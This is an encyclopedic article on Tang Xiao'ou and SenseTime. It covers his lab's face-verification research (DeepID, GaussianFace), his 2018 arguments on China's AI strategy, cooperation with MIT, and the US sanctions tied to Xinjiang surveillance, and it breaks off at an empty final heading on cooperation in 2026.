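# Tang Xiao'ou on China's place in the global AI race

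## 2001 to 2016: the research record behind Tang's argument

Tang Xiao'ou (汤晓鸥, 1968–2023) was a Chinese computer scientist who published as Xiaoou Tang and also used the name Sean Tang. He taught at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and founded SenseTime (商汤科技), an AI company that grew out of his research on face recognition. His field was computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from photographs and video. He argued publicly that China should compete in AI through original research and trained people, apply AI in its existing industries, and cooperate with the United States. By original research (原创, *yuanchuang*) he meant being the first to create a method, rather than copying or adapting one made elsewhere. His main example came from his own laboratory.

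### Career and laboratory

Tang came from Anshan, in the north-eastern province of Liaoning. He earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in 1990, a master's from the University of Rochester in 1991 and a doctorate from MIT in 1996, according to *AI and Computer Vision*, MIT CSAIL's notice for his talk on SenseTime. According to the CV in X-MOL's *汤晓鸥*, an entry in a Chinese directory of researchers, he joined the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) as an assistant professor in January 1998 and became a full professor in March 2005. That month he also took charge of the visual computing group at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where he stayed until January 2008. From 2009 he also held a post at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Some of his face-recognition papers from 2014 and 2015 list both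 his Hong Kong and Shenzhen addresses.

Tang set up the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab) at CUHK in 2001. According to the website Pandayoo, he had little money and few connections in Hong Kong at first, and the best local graduates preferred to go to the United States. In a press release, CUHK (2016) mentioned two product features that came from the work with Microsoft: a search for similar images in Bing and a webcam effect in MSN.

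### The top vision conferences, and a count without a source

Computer vision researchers publish their main results at conferences more than in journals. The three most important conferences are CVPR (every year), ICCV (odd years) and ECCV (even years), and their reviewers reject most submissions. According to CUHK Multimedia Laboratory's *Older News*, CVPR accepted 353 of 1,250 submissions in 2007 and selected only 60 of the accepted papers for talks, while ECCV accepted about a fifth of submissions in 2006.

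Every accepted paper lists its authors' institutions, so anyone can count papers by laboratory, company or country, and the totals have become a rough ranking. In 2021, SenseTime described itself as first in the world by number of papers at the three conferences since 2015. Prizes at the conferences are also treated as a sign of rank, and MMLab presented its best-paper award at CVPR 2009 as the first for Asia. Paper counts are a crude measure because they give a paper that changes the field the same weight as one that nobody reads, and they favour large groups.

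By this measure MMLab was a strong laboratory for its size. It had seven papers at CVPR in 2004, twelve in 2014 and eighteen in 2016. At ICCV 2013 it had sixteen of the 454 papers, or about 3.5 per cent. *2013 ICCV 文章列表*, a copy of the organisers' results, gives that total.

Accounts of Tang's career often give a much larger share, saying that MMLab wrote about half of all the deep-learning papers at CVPR and ICCV from 2011 to 2013. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, so that they learn which features of an image matter. The figure has no traceable source, and it is unclear which papers were counted. The laboratory's own output can be checked against *Deep Learning*, a CUHK Multimedia Laboratory project page that lists the group's publications. It has none from 2011 and ten from the later meetings: two at CVPR 2012, two at CVPR 2013 and six at ICCV 2013. Tang is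 named on six of them, and all ten include Wang Xiaogang, a former student of his who had become a professor at CUHK.

Assuming the list is complete, its ten papers would make up half the total only if the five meetings of those years accepted about twenty deep-learning papers between them, which is possible because the method was still rare. In *Deep Learning in Object Detection, Segmentation, and Recognition*, a set of slides on the group's work, Wang recalled how quickly that changed. At the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, a deep network from the University of Toronto won with an error rate of 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the next entry, which used hand-designed features. A year later all of the top twenty groups used deep learning. The share also depends on what one counts as deep learning and which conferences one includes.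 The Toronto network, the most influential of these papers, is not counted because it appeared at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. The claim is best read as saying that MMLab was early, which its publication list supports, because the figure of half is unproven.

In its 2016 release, CUHK called MMLab the first team in Hong Kong to apply deep learning to computer vision, but further down the same page it repeated the claim without limiting it to Hong Kong. The broader claim is wrong, because Sumit Chopra, Raia Hadsell and Yann LeCun had published a neural network for comparing faces at CVPR in 2005, in a paper that Tang's group cited.

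### The test: do two photographs show one person?

Tang became known outside his field for results in face verification, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The program does not have to identify the person, and normally it has never encountered them before. The task is difficult because lighting, angle, age, expression or make-up can make two pictures of one face differ more than pictures of two different faces.

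From 2007 the standard test was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people that researchers at the University of Massachusetts collected from the internet. A program has to decide whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 fixed pairs show the same person. Half of the pairs do, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. Early methods reached about 60 per cent.

In 2014 three groups of results came out within a few months. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes Facebook's system, which fits a three-dimensional model to the face, turns it to the front, and then passes it through a nine-layer network. The company trained the system on four million photographs of more than 4,000 people, then the largest collection of faces anyone had used. It scored 97.35 per cent.

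At CUHK, Lu and Tang (2014) did not use a neural network in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*. Their method cuts the face into small overlapping patches and describes the texture of each. It then learns to tell matching pairs from others using Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that adjusts its complexity to the data. They objected to deep networks because someone has to fix the number of layers beforehand. Much of the gain came from adding four other collections of faces to the training material. The half of the system that extracts features rose from 89.33 per cent with LFW data alone to 97.79 per cent with all four added. The full system reached 98.52 per cent.

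### How the DeepID networks work

The third line of work, also from CUHK, is a series of networks called DeepID. To compare faces, they turn each photograph into a short list of numbers that is similar for photographs of the same person and dissimilar for photographs of different people.

In 2013 the group trained 480 networks to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, and reached 92.57 per cent accuracy, as Wang reported. The networks learned little from this task because a yes-or-no answer carries little information. The first DeepID, in 2014, was trained on the much harder task of identifying which of thousands of people a photograph shows. It reached 97.45 per cent, level with Facebook's result within the margin of error. The second version, DeepID2, combined the two tasks, and *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (Sun, Wang and Tang,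 2014) explains why that helps.

During training the network receives a penalty for each of two kinds of error. The identification penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct person out of 8,192. It is zero when the network is certain and right, and it grows as *p* falls. To keep it low the network has to produce lists that differ clearly from person to person. But nothing in this penalty forces two photographs of the same person to produce the *same* list. The verification penalty does that. For two photographs with lists *f*₁ and *f*₂ it is

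- ½‖*f*₁ − *f*₂‖² if they show one person, so that any distance between the lists costs something;
- ½ max(0, *m* − ‖*f*₁ − *f*₂‖)² if they show two people, so that the pair costs something only while the lists are closer than a margin *m*.

Training minimises the first penalty plus λ times the second. With λ at zero, the photographs of each person scatter widely and the groups overlap. With the verification penalty alone, the lists of different people collapse together. A small weight of 0.05 avoided both problems. Sun and colleagues found that the second penalty raised accuracy on a single network from 92.73 to 95.12 per cent. Accuracy was 94.87 per cent when they applied it only to pairs showing one person and 92.98 per cent when they applied it only to pairs showing two, so nearly all the benefit came from pulling the photographs of one person together.

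The finished system finds 21 landmarks on the face, straightens the image and cuts out patches of different size and position. Separate networks turn each patch into 160 numbers. The 25 most useful patches give 4,000 numbers, which a standard compression step reduces to 180. To compare two faces, a statistical model takes their lists of 180 numbers and compares how probable they are if the faces belong to one person or to two. This version scored 98.97 per cent and needed 35 milliseconds per face on one graphics processor. Repeating the selection with other patches and merging seven such systems produced the widely quoted figure of 99.15 per cent.

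The training material was 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, none of whom appear in LFW. Facebook had used about twenty times as many photographs but less than half as many people, and the experiments showed accuracy still rising as the number of people grew. This is the best evidence in the record for Tang's later argument, since a university group overtook one of the largest American companies with a better training method and far less data. The advantage was hard to keep, as Google's FaceNet used 200 million photographs of eight million people, according to *VIPLFaceNet* (2016).

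Sun and colleagues acknowledged that they had built on earlier work. They took the verification penalty from 2006 work by Hadsell and others and the final statistical model from a 2012 paper, and other researchers had already trained on both exercises together to recognise ordinary objects. The CUHK group applied the combination to faces, tuned it to work on strangers, and explained its effect. This was original research in the way that most good engineering papers are, but it was some way from inventing deep learning. GaussianFace was more of a departure, and it held the lead for about two months.

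### What beating humans meant

The table compares machine and human scores. The human scores come from an experiment that Neeraj Kumar and colleagues published in 2009. The last two machine scores come from *DeepID3* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2015), which covers the later versions of the series.

| System or group | Picture | Accuracy (%) | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
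| DeepFace (Facebook) | face only | 97.35 | 159 |
| DeepID | face only | 97.45 | 153 |
| Humans | face only | 97.53 | 148 |
| GaussianFace | face only | 98.52 | 89 |
| DeepID2 | face only | 99.15 | 51 |
| Humans | whole photograph | 99.20 | 48 |
| DeepID2+ | face only | 99.47 | 32 |
| DeepID3 | face only | 99.53 | 28 |

When people and software could both see only the face, GaussianFace was more accurate than people, and DeepID2 made about a third as many errors as they did. People do better when they can also use hair, shoulders and background, and the DeepID2 paper claimed only to be "on par" with that higher score. CUHK later wrote that DeepID2, with its 99.15 per cent accuracy, "outperformed human eyes", which is true only for pictures cropped to the face. DeepID2+ passed the higher human score at the end of 2014.

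Lu and Tang themselves thought that surpassing people on LFW "may only be symbolically significant". The people in the experiment were matching strangers' faces, and people are far better with faces they know, even in bad light or from an odd angle. The program had trained on thousands of faces under every condition. Taigman and colleagues pointed out that about 75 per cent of the people in LFW are men, and that most of the pictures are of celebrities, taken by professional photographers. A high score on LFW is therefore weak evidence of how well a program would handle images from a dim corridor camera or faces from groups that are scarce in the collection.

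By early 2015 the test could measure little further improvement. DeepID3 used a much deeper architecture adapted from networks built at Oxford and Google, and at first it seemed to score 0.06 percentage points higher than DeepID2+. But three of the 6,000 pairs were mislabelled, and after correcting the labels Sun and colleagues reported that both systems scored 99.52 per cent.

Liang Ding, who co-wrote that paper, worked for SenseTime. Tang and his team had founded the company in 2014 to turn the face-recognition research into products, and SenseTime's *Core Technology* would also describe it as "adhering to originality". CUHK's *SenseTime* places the founding in Hong Kong, but a press tribute in SenseTime's *媒体报道* ("media coverage") places it in Beijing.

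DeepID3 also reported an experiment closer to the work a company would do for building managers or the police. The system had one photograph of each of 596 people and was given 596 new pictures of them mixed with 9,494 pictures of strangers. It had to name the people it had on file and reject everyone else. With the threshold set to let through one stranger in a hundred, it correctly named 81.4 per cent of the people on file and missed nearly one in five. DeepFace had managed 44.5 per cent, so the Hong Kong group's lead was larger here than on the famous test.

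## 2017 and 2018: the case for original research and for AI in existing industries

By the end of 2017 Tang was drawing a conclusion about the whole country from this record. According to the abstract, CUHK's *China's AI Renaissance*, his talk that December was about how Hong Kong and China could lead the world in both AI research and industrial use. He planned to use his own laboratory and SenseTime as evidence. His talk at MIT drew on the same experience but had a narrower subject. MIT CSAIL announced that he would discuss the advantage of combining academic research with industrial application, Hong Kong as a place to develop AI, and the making of SenseTime. Other Chinese technology leaders were equally confident about industry, but Tang's claim about research set him apart. The one-sentence abstract of his December talk did not include an argument for that claim.

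### The speech in Shanghai

Tang made the case at greater length on 17 September 2018, at the first World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. The text of his speech comes from Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (2018), a third-party compilation of transcripts that misprints his surname as 杨 (Yang) and covers only the "main content" of each speech. But it identifies the speaker as SenseTime's founder and a CUHK professor, and a same-day news report, Yicai Global's *AI Needs Integrating With Traditional Industries, SenseTime Founder Says* (2018), matches it on the speaker and on the main points about industry and company culture.

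The title, 人工智能，大爱无疆, was a pun. 大爱 (*da ai*) means "great love" and ends in the sound "ai", and 无疆 means "without borders". Tang had two borders in mind, one between countries and one between AI and traditional industries. Most of the speech was about the second.

He started with about ten techniques running on a Chinese television drama. The software picked out objects, recognised faces, estimated ages and expressions, marked 240 points on each face, and tried to work out the plot and how the characters were related. Tang said a program that can follow the plot can place advertisements better, and showed a car advertisement inserted into the film *In the Mood for Love*. In the last demonstration, which SenseTime had built with the makers of Tencent's game *Honor of Kings*, characters from the game appeared in whatever scene a phone camera was filming.

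Tang's main point was that AI has to combine with traditional industries, and that its value lies in making them more efficient rather than overthrowing them. Yicai Global reported that he called this combination "AI+". Earlier speakers that morning had been harsher. Jack Ma, the chairman of Alibaba, predicted that manufacturers that could not use intelligent technology would fail, and argued that governments should not worry about whether driverless cars ended the taxi trade. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, expected new companies to replace those that were slow to adopt AI.

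Tang's gentler line suited his business, since SenseTime sold technology to companies in other industries and could hardly threaten its own customers. He told the audience that the work was difficult because an AI company has to understand many industries and grow fast. Only a fairly large company, he said, can negotiate and cooperate with the companies in those industries. He added that management and culture become very important once a company has quickly grown to several thousand employees, and that a company that cannot survive need not think about profits or partners. Wang Xiaogang, who founded SenseTime with him, recalled in an article for CUHK that their own company once had only enough cash for another week, and that Tang put in his own money.

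Others at the company described the strategy in similar terms. FinanceAsia's *SenseTime's vision* (2017) reported the company's ambition to become the "State Grid of AI", a reference to the state company that supplies most of China's electricity. Wang told the South China Morning Post that SenseTime served many industries, from education to health care, because any single industry might soon be saturated.

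The demonstrations only modestly supported this principle, because film advertising and phone games were already digital businesses and Tang showed nothing from a factory or a hospital. His 2019 talk, *Living with AI for a Day*, added navigation, driving and health care, presented as episodes in a SenseTime researcher's working day. Neither the demonstrations nor the talk included a figure for what customers gained, so "AI+" was at this stage more a business plan than a proven result.

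### Wolves and black sheep

Chinese managers speak of "wolf culture" (狼性文化) when they want their staff to compete aggressively and as a pack. Tang said he had looked at the culture of many large companies and found wolf culture at a lot of the Chinese ones. He quoted a saying that not a blade of grass grows after the wolves have passed, and added that he had never understood why wolves would eat grass. His serious objection was that someone who wins every negotiation has really lost, because nobody will come back to work with them. This argument is practical as well as moral for a company that depends on partners in many industries.

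SenseTime's animal was therefore the sheep, which was also Tang's birth sign. Sheep follow the herd, which he admitted did not fit the company's "original spirit" (原创精神), so he chose a black sheep, a mutation that dares to innovate. He finished by adapting Deng Xiaoping's remark about black and white cats to say that any sheep that gives milk is a good sheep, and by showing pictures of striped "zebra sheep". SenseTime had used a generative adversarial network to make these from a photograph of a white sheep. In this kind of system, one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones.

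Yicai Global's report includes the black sheep but not the wolves. Other sources support the part about wolves. In a tribute that SenseTime reprinted, the technology outlet 36Kr wrote that Tang had explicitly rejected wolf culture. An early employee told 36Kr that a black sheep goes its own way and does what it thinks right, but also has sympathy and empathy. An obituary, Asia Business Daily's *[News Figures] Founder of China's Largest AI Company 'Tang Xiao'ou' Passes Away*, draws the same contrast between empathy and wolf culture, and reports that Tang often said, "Do what no one else has done."

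The black sheep thus combined Tang's two aims, since cooperation serves the plan to work inside existing industries and independence serves original research. These aims can also conflict. A supplier with customers in a dozen industries spends much of its time on what they ask for, while a laboratory doing original research will often produce things that nobody has ordered. Tang did not address this conflict in the speech.

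SenseTime's motto is 坚持原创，让AI引领人类进步, roughly "persist in original work and let AI lead human progress". On the website for its 2022 forum, SenseTime (2022) described this as its mission since its founding. The English slogan on the same site, "AI for a Better Tomorrow", leaves out originality. The motto is the company's wording, but it matches what Tang had been saying.

### The application advantage, and what Tang left out

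In 2018 the usual case for China's chances in AI rested instead on the application advantage, the claim that China gains from its large market, plentiful data and many places to use the technology. Several speakers at WAIC relied on some version of it. Jack Ma called data the means of production of the future. Lei Jun of the phone maker Xiaomi listed his company's strengths as its users, devices and huge stock of data. Robin Li advised most companies to use AI technology that others had already developed, rather than reinvent it, and to build up their own data.

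Ma Huateng, the head of Tencent, applied the idea to the two countries. He called America's advanced technology and China's many uses for AI natural complements, and expected them to remain so for a long time. He was arguing for cooperation, and compared competition in AI to the Olympics, in which rivals push one another to improve. Tencent had opened an AI laboratory in Seattle the year before. But his division of labour left invention mostly to America, whereas Tang had claimed both invention and application for China in "China's AI Renaissance".

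Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China and now headed the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, made the most detailed case for the application advantage. He had just published the bestseller *AI Superpowers*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, his interviewer summarized its thesis as a move from an "age of expertise" to an "age of implementation", and Lee agreed. He thought AI had had one real breakthrough in 62 years, deep learning, and the work now was to apply it in one field after another. Lee (2020) described this as "AI Becoming Toolbox" in a set of lecture slides, *The Era of AI*.

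Once everyone has the same tools, the advantage goes to whoever has the most people to use them and the most data. Lee estimated that the United States had ten times as many of the thousand or so top experts, but that China had more of the next hundred thousand and far more of the next million. He guessed that a Chinese service had three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and recorded three to four times as much about each of them, because people in China paid, travelled and ordered food by phone. Multiplying the two guesses gave about ten times as much data. More data, he argued, would improve a system more than hiring "three brilliant scientists". He also counted China's "gladiatorial" entrepreneurs, who want everyone else to lose, as a strength. Tang complained about this kind of person, whom he compared to wolves.

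The word "data" does not appear in the transcript of Tang's speech or the abstracts of his talks, and there are no grounds for counting him among those who held that China would win through its users' data. In the CUHK article, Wang recalled that Facebook had samples from 7.5 million people when the CUHK team had 200,000 samples, and that other people might have given up, but Tang did not. The Facebook figure does not match the paper by Taigman and colleagues, who trained on about 4,000 people. Wang also gave this account after Tang's death, but it fits the DeepID results. Lee named face recognition among the fields where the most valuable companies were Chinese and offered data as a main reason, but the research behind the best-known of those companies had succeeded with less data than its American rival.

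Tang did not set out step by step why original methods mattered so much to him, but his situation suggests the reasoning. If everyone has the same methods, the advantage goes to whoever holds the data, and in China that meant Alibaba, Tencent and the other big platforms, not SenseTime. In the *Honor of Kings* demonstration, Tencent had the players and SenseTime contributed the technique. A supplier in that position needs something its partner cannot get elsewhere, and adapting published work will not provide it, because the partner's engineers can read the same papers. Similarly, a country that only applies other people's inventions does well as long as the inventors share them and nobody invents something better.

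Original methods do not stay scarce either, which weakens this argument. Tang's group published its own, and within a year Google did better with far more photographs. The advantage lasts only if the same people keep producing new methods, which is presumably why Tang told the Shanghai audience that the core of AI was talent.

Lee and Tang therefore disagreed less about China than about the next ten years of research. Lee conceded that his forecast assumed no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, that this assumption "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if one did come.

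### The breakthrough Lee had not expected

It came in the form of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write and program. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Huang Ping, who studies innovation at CUHK's sister university in Shenzhen, wrote in a September 2025 essay that the United States kept "absolute leadership in both software and hardware" between 2020 and 2023. The essay appeared in English in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*. Lee's reservation proved more accurate than his forecast. Records of payments and bicycle rides probably helped little in training a model on text, and a tenfold lead in them did not put Chinese companies in front.

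That supports Tang's view that new methods matter, but Huang disagreed with Tang about whether China can produce them. He argued that China is weak at original breakthroughs, or going "from 0 to 1", and strong at improving inventions and selling them on a large scale, or going "from 1 to 10", citing high-speed rail, mobile payments and electric cars. He attributed this to culture. Following the philosopher Wu Guosheng, he held that China lacks a tradition of knowledge for its own sake but has a very strong tradition of learning for practical use. He concluded that the state should not spend disproportionately on basic research, but should create demand for AI by having its own companies and departments buy it.

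Huang describes the pattern convincingly, but his explanation for it is weaker. A centuries-old tradition cannot easily explain why the gap narrowed in two years, as he says it did. He credited DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model released in 2024, with matching the best closed models in some respects while running much more cheaply, thanks to changes in its architecture. An interest in usefulness also does not rule out new methods. Lin Dahua, another of SenseTime's founders, told CUHK that Tang always insisted research must have an impact on society. Tang's laboratory nevertheless led the world in face verification for a time.

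The disagreement is partly over the meaning of "original." Huang reserved the word for creating something from nothing. By that standard DeepID, which combined and adapted earlier ideas, is not original, and neither is DeepSeek. Tang and SenseTime used the word for being first with a method, which is easier to achieve and more common. Huang is probably right about most of China's record under his stricter definition, but there are good Chinese examples of originality in Tang's sense from both before and after 2018.

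### How the models compare now

In 2025, Huang described the two countries' models as differing in performance and ecosystem "within the same generation", whereas the United States had once been a whole generation ahead. This still holds at the end of 2026. American companies have the strongest models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese.

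The Chinese companies compete largely on cost. Campbell (2026), in *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*, reported that MiniMax, a Shanghai company, aimed to offer services comparable to OpenAI's for about a tenth of the price. He also reported that Airbnb had dropped ChatGPT for Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". In January 2025, DeepSeek startled investors with R1, a model comparable to ChatGPT that it said needed only a fraction of the usual chips, though others dispute how few it used. If DeepSeek's claim is even roughly right, R1 resembles the CUHK result of 2014.

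The scarce resource has shifted from photographs in 2014 to computing power now, which neither Tang in his speech nor Lee in his list of Chinese strengths took into account. According to Campbell, Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has about 76 per cent of the processing power and two-thirds of the memory bandwidth of the H200, Nvidia's second-best chip. Robin Li told Campbell that China was "a few years" behind in chips, though catching up fast in models.

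Tang's other proposal, AI inside existing industries, has since become national policy. In August 2025 the government announced an "AI+" initiative, which aims to bring AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. Tang used the same name in 2018, but nothing links the plan to him. There are early results in transport, where Baidu's driverless taxis give about 250,000 rides a week, roughly as many as those of the American company Waymo. The outcome for the whole economy is still uncertain. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, told Campbell that good benchmark scores are different from real gains in business productivity, and that the United States is "very well positioned" for what he called a diffusion marathon. Until now the United States has been far quicker than China at spreading general-purpose technologies through its economy. A large market evidently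 does not spread a technology by itself, and one plausible reason is that, as Tang warned, an AI company must first learn each trade.

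## 2018 to 2022: cooperation with the United States, and the sanctions on SenseTime

The title of Tang's Shanghai speech also referred to borders between countries, but he spent only a few sentences on them. According to the transcript from Fujian University of Technology, he said that AI needs the joint effort of every country, so academic research in it has no borders. Near the end, he added that the Pacific was big enough for the AI of both China and the United States.

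The remark was less daring than it sounds, because President Xi Jinping had been saying for years that the Pacific had room for both China and the United States, and Shanghai's party secretary had opened the conference by reading a letter from Xi about developing AI together. But Tang also gave a reason of his own, a warning about winning every negotiation. He offered it as advice to companies and left the audience to apply it to countries.

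The argument is hard to extend from companies to countries. A company wants its partners to stay solvent, whereas a government that fears a rival's army may accept a loss if the rival loses more. Tang also could not rely on Ma Huateng's division of labour between China and the United States, and countries that are good at the same things are competitors as well as partners.

### The alliance with MIT

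In February 2018 Tang's company, SenseTime, and his old university, MIT, set up the MIT-SenseTime Alliance on Artificial Intelligence. According to MIT News' *MIT and SenseTime announce effort to advance artificial intelligence research*, SenseTime was the first company to join the MIT Intelligence Quest, a university-wide programme that had started earlier that month. The alliance was to support work on computer vision, medical imaging, robotics and algorithms inspired by human intelligence. Tang said he was confident it would bring together "the world's best and brightest talent". Eric Grimson, who had been one of his doctoral advisers and was now MIT's chancellor for academic advancement, said Tang was always looking for gifted young people and encouraging them to apply to MIT.

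Tang told the WAIC audience that MIT's president had come to Shanghai in April to sign the agreement. In August MIT News announced the first grants, for 27 projects with about 50 principal investigators, in fields from engineering to architecture and the humanities. Each project was to last a year and get new work started. The money went from SenseTime to MIT, and in return SenseTime presumably gained reputation and contact with researchers it might one day hire.

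### A global alliance with one American member

Tang said the MIT agreement had given him the idea of a wider one. The Global AI Academic Alliance held its launch ceremony on the morning of his speech. Liu (2018), in *The Global Artificial Intelligence Academic Alliance Initiated by HIT is Established*, a news item from the Harbin Institute of Technology, listed its 16 founders, which were SenseTime and 15 universities:

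- eleven in mainland China: Tsinghua, Zhejiang, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, the University of Science and Technology of China, Tongji, Beihang, Xi'an Jiaotong, Harbin, Shanghai University and ShanghaiTech;
- CUHK in Hong Kong;
- three abroad: MIT, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the University of Sydney.

It was thus mainly a Chinese network, with MIT as its only American member. CUHK (2018) described its purpose as exchange between disciplines, international collaboration and the training of researchers. Liu's list of plans was longer and more nationally focused, and included helping the government improve its AI investment, incubating companies, setting industry standards and building a platform for national AI laboratories.

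Tang hosted a discussion among the university leaders at Shanghai Jiao Tong that week, including Grimson and the head of the University of Sydney. The founders planned regular seminars, workshops and conferences, but there seems to be no public record of the alliance after its launch. It is unclear whether the sanctions ended it or it had never properly begun.

Personal ties lasted longer. A few weeks before the sanctions, Tang moderated a panel at SenseTime's forum during the 2019 WAIC with a sociologist from the University of Chicago, executives from the American chip company Qualcomm and the investment firm Citadel, and Grimson, according to the programme published by SenseTime (2019).

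### October 2019: the Entity List

On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive American technology without a licence. SenseTime was one of 28 Chinese organisations listed, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations* (2019), a law firm's note to clients. Some were AI and surveillance companies and others were government agencies in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. The Trump administration said it listed them because they had a part in the repression of China's Muslim minority (Associated Press, 2019).

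A SenseTime spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company was "deeply disappointed" and would work with the authorities to resolve the matter (*Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company*, 2019). In a longer version of the statement, which WorldECR (2019) printed, SenseTime added that it obeyed the law wherever it operated and was writing a code of ethics for AI. SenseTime did not deny in either passage that police in Xinjiang used its products. Its appeal to local law is also weak, because the authorities accused of the repression make and enforce the law there. SenseTime had done business in Xinjiang through a security joint venture, but the Financial Times reported in April 2019 that it had sold its stake.

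The immediate damage was small. According to *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, the Chinese government accused the United States of interfering in its domestic affairs, while the companies generally played down the effect on their earnings. Hawkins (2020), in *Banned, But Not Broken*, also judged the effect smaller than people had expected, and put SenseTime's value at more than $7 billion. The longer-term risk was in hardware, because SenseTime trained its networks on graphics processors. Synced (2018) had listed Nvidia, the American company that makes the best ones, as a strategic partner.

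The effect on research is harder to trace. MIT told Bloomberg that it would review its relations with every listed organisation and change them where necessary. It had cut ties with Huawei and ZTE earlier that year. It also held shares in Megvii, another face-recognition company on the new list. MIT still included the alliance in its 2019 annual report. In February 2020 it ended its partnership with iFlytek, a listed speech-recognition company, without giving a reason. SenseTime had given its money as a single gift in 2018, and MIT said it had no plans to return it. Since the 27 projects were to run for only a year, there was little left to cancel. The alliance appears to have lapsed without any announced decision to end it.

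American export rules do not cover openly published research, and joint publication continued. SenseTime's 2021 ethics report, *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观*, describes a paper with Rutgers University in New Jersey that ECCV accepted in July 2020, nine months after the listing. Hospitals often cannot share medical images for privacy reasons, so the researchers used a generative adversarial network spread across several hospitals, which let a model learn from all of their images without the images leaving the building. Tang's claim that research has no borders therefore held for published papers, but not for equipment or, in practice, for a university's willingness to take SenseTime's money.

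### December 2021: the investment ban

The second sanction came as SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong. On 10 December 2021 the US Treasury placed it on a list of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies", in which Americans may not invest. The Treasury gave more specific grounds than those of 2019. It said a SenseTime subsidiary in Shenzhen had developed face-recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying Uyghurs.

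This time SenseTime denied the charge. TechNode's *SenseTime may delay HK IPO after US investment blacklisting* (2021) quotes a statement the company issued the following day, which "strongly opposed" the designation and called the accusations groundless and a misunderstanding of its business. No court had examined the evidence for either sanction, so the public record consists largely of the American government's findings and the company's rejection of them.

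SenseTime had already put off an earlier attempt to list because of the Hong Kong protests of 2019. The ban now led it to postpone the listing again, by about two weeks, and to exclude American investors, a large group of possible shareholders, from the sale. Trading began on 30 December.

### The surveillance objection

The sanctions raised a problem for Tang's position that holds regardless of what SenseTime did in Xinjiang. Face verification works as well for a police force as for someone unlocking a phone. A network trained only to tell people apart also tends to learn sex and ethnicity, because those traits help with the task. Once the method is public, its inventors cannot control who uses it or on whom. On this view, computer vision is a poor example of science without borders, because sharing it may harm people whom a state wants to watch.

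Tang presented the close link between his laboratory and his company as an advantage, which would have made it difficult for him to reply that he was speaking of academic research and not of products. MIT's announcement of the alliance listed security among the industries that SenseTime served, so the university could not claim to be unaware of that work. Zulkayda Mamat, a Uyghur graduate student who had criticised MIT's ties with Chinese AI companies, urged the university to keep re-examining all of them.

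The objection also has limits, because ending a partnership does not withdraw a method already published, and police in any country, including the United States, can read the DeepID papers. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology at the consultancy Eurasia Group, warned against treating all the listed companies alike without looking at what each was doing in Xinjiang. The objection is therefore strongest against particular customers and funders. A university, for example, can publish openly and still refuse a grant from a company that sells to the police in Xinjiang.

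### The company's ethics report

SenseTime's longest reply was its ethics report, issued in November 2021, a few weeks before the Treasury acted. The report is a company statement, and nothing connects its wording to Tang. SenseTime organised it around three principles: sustainable development, putting people first, and controllable technology. Under the first principle in the table of contents, the company described the right to development as the greatest social responsibility and human right. It cited China's success in lifting 850 million people out of poverty as evidence.

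Rising incomes are a real achievement, but they do not show whether police used face recognition against Uyghurs, as the United States alleged, and a person can gain from development and still suffer from surveillance.

The privacy rules are more relevant. SenseTime wrote that customers must confirm that they obtained their data lawfully and that end users agreed to the stated purpose. This makes sense for the Chengdu metro, where passengers can opt in to paying by face at the gate. It offers little protection to someone filmed by a street camera, because the customer is the police and the person filmed hasn't agreed to anything.

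The company also treated ethics as partly local, holding that each civilisation's ethics come from its own history and that countries set different standards for technology to suit their circumstances. On this view, research could be shared freely across borders, but each country would judge its uses for itself. That position suited a company with offices from Kyoto to Riyadh. Elsewhere in the report, however, SenseTime wrote that AI should protect the basic rights of minorities. It also wrote that responsibility for a tool rests with the people who develop, use and regulate it, which implies that a developer cannot leave ethical questions entirely to its customer.

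In the third principle, "controllable" means both complying with rules, such as those on privacy, and having independent control of core technology. SenseTime considered the second meaning more important. Two years after the United States added the company to the Entity List, its ethics had come to include protection against being cut off by a supplier.

### What Tang said afterwards

Tang seems to have left public replies to the company. SenseTime and its spokeswoman made the statements of 2019 and 2021, and he is not known to have commented on Xinjiang or on either sanction.

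The nearest thing to a comment from Tang on the sanctions is a passage from SenseTime's 2022 annual meeting, which National Business Daily quoted after his death and SenseTime reprinted. Tang told the staff that their difficulties grew every year but so did their opportunities, and that they were solving these problems so that the next generation would not face them. He thought the world was fair in the end, and asked why the work would have fallen to them if it were not so hard. He did not say which difficulties he meant. The sanctions were an obvious one, but it would be wrong to read the passage as an answer to the charges. He did not mention the United States in it or withdraw what he had said about the Pacific.

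### Where cooperation stands in 2026

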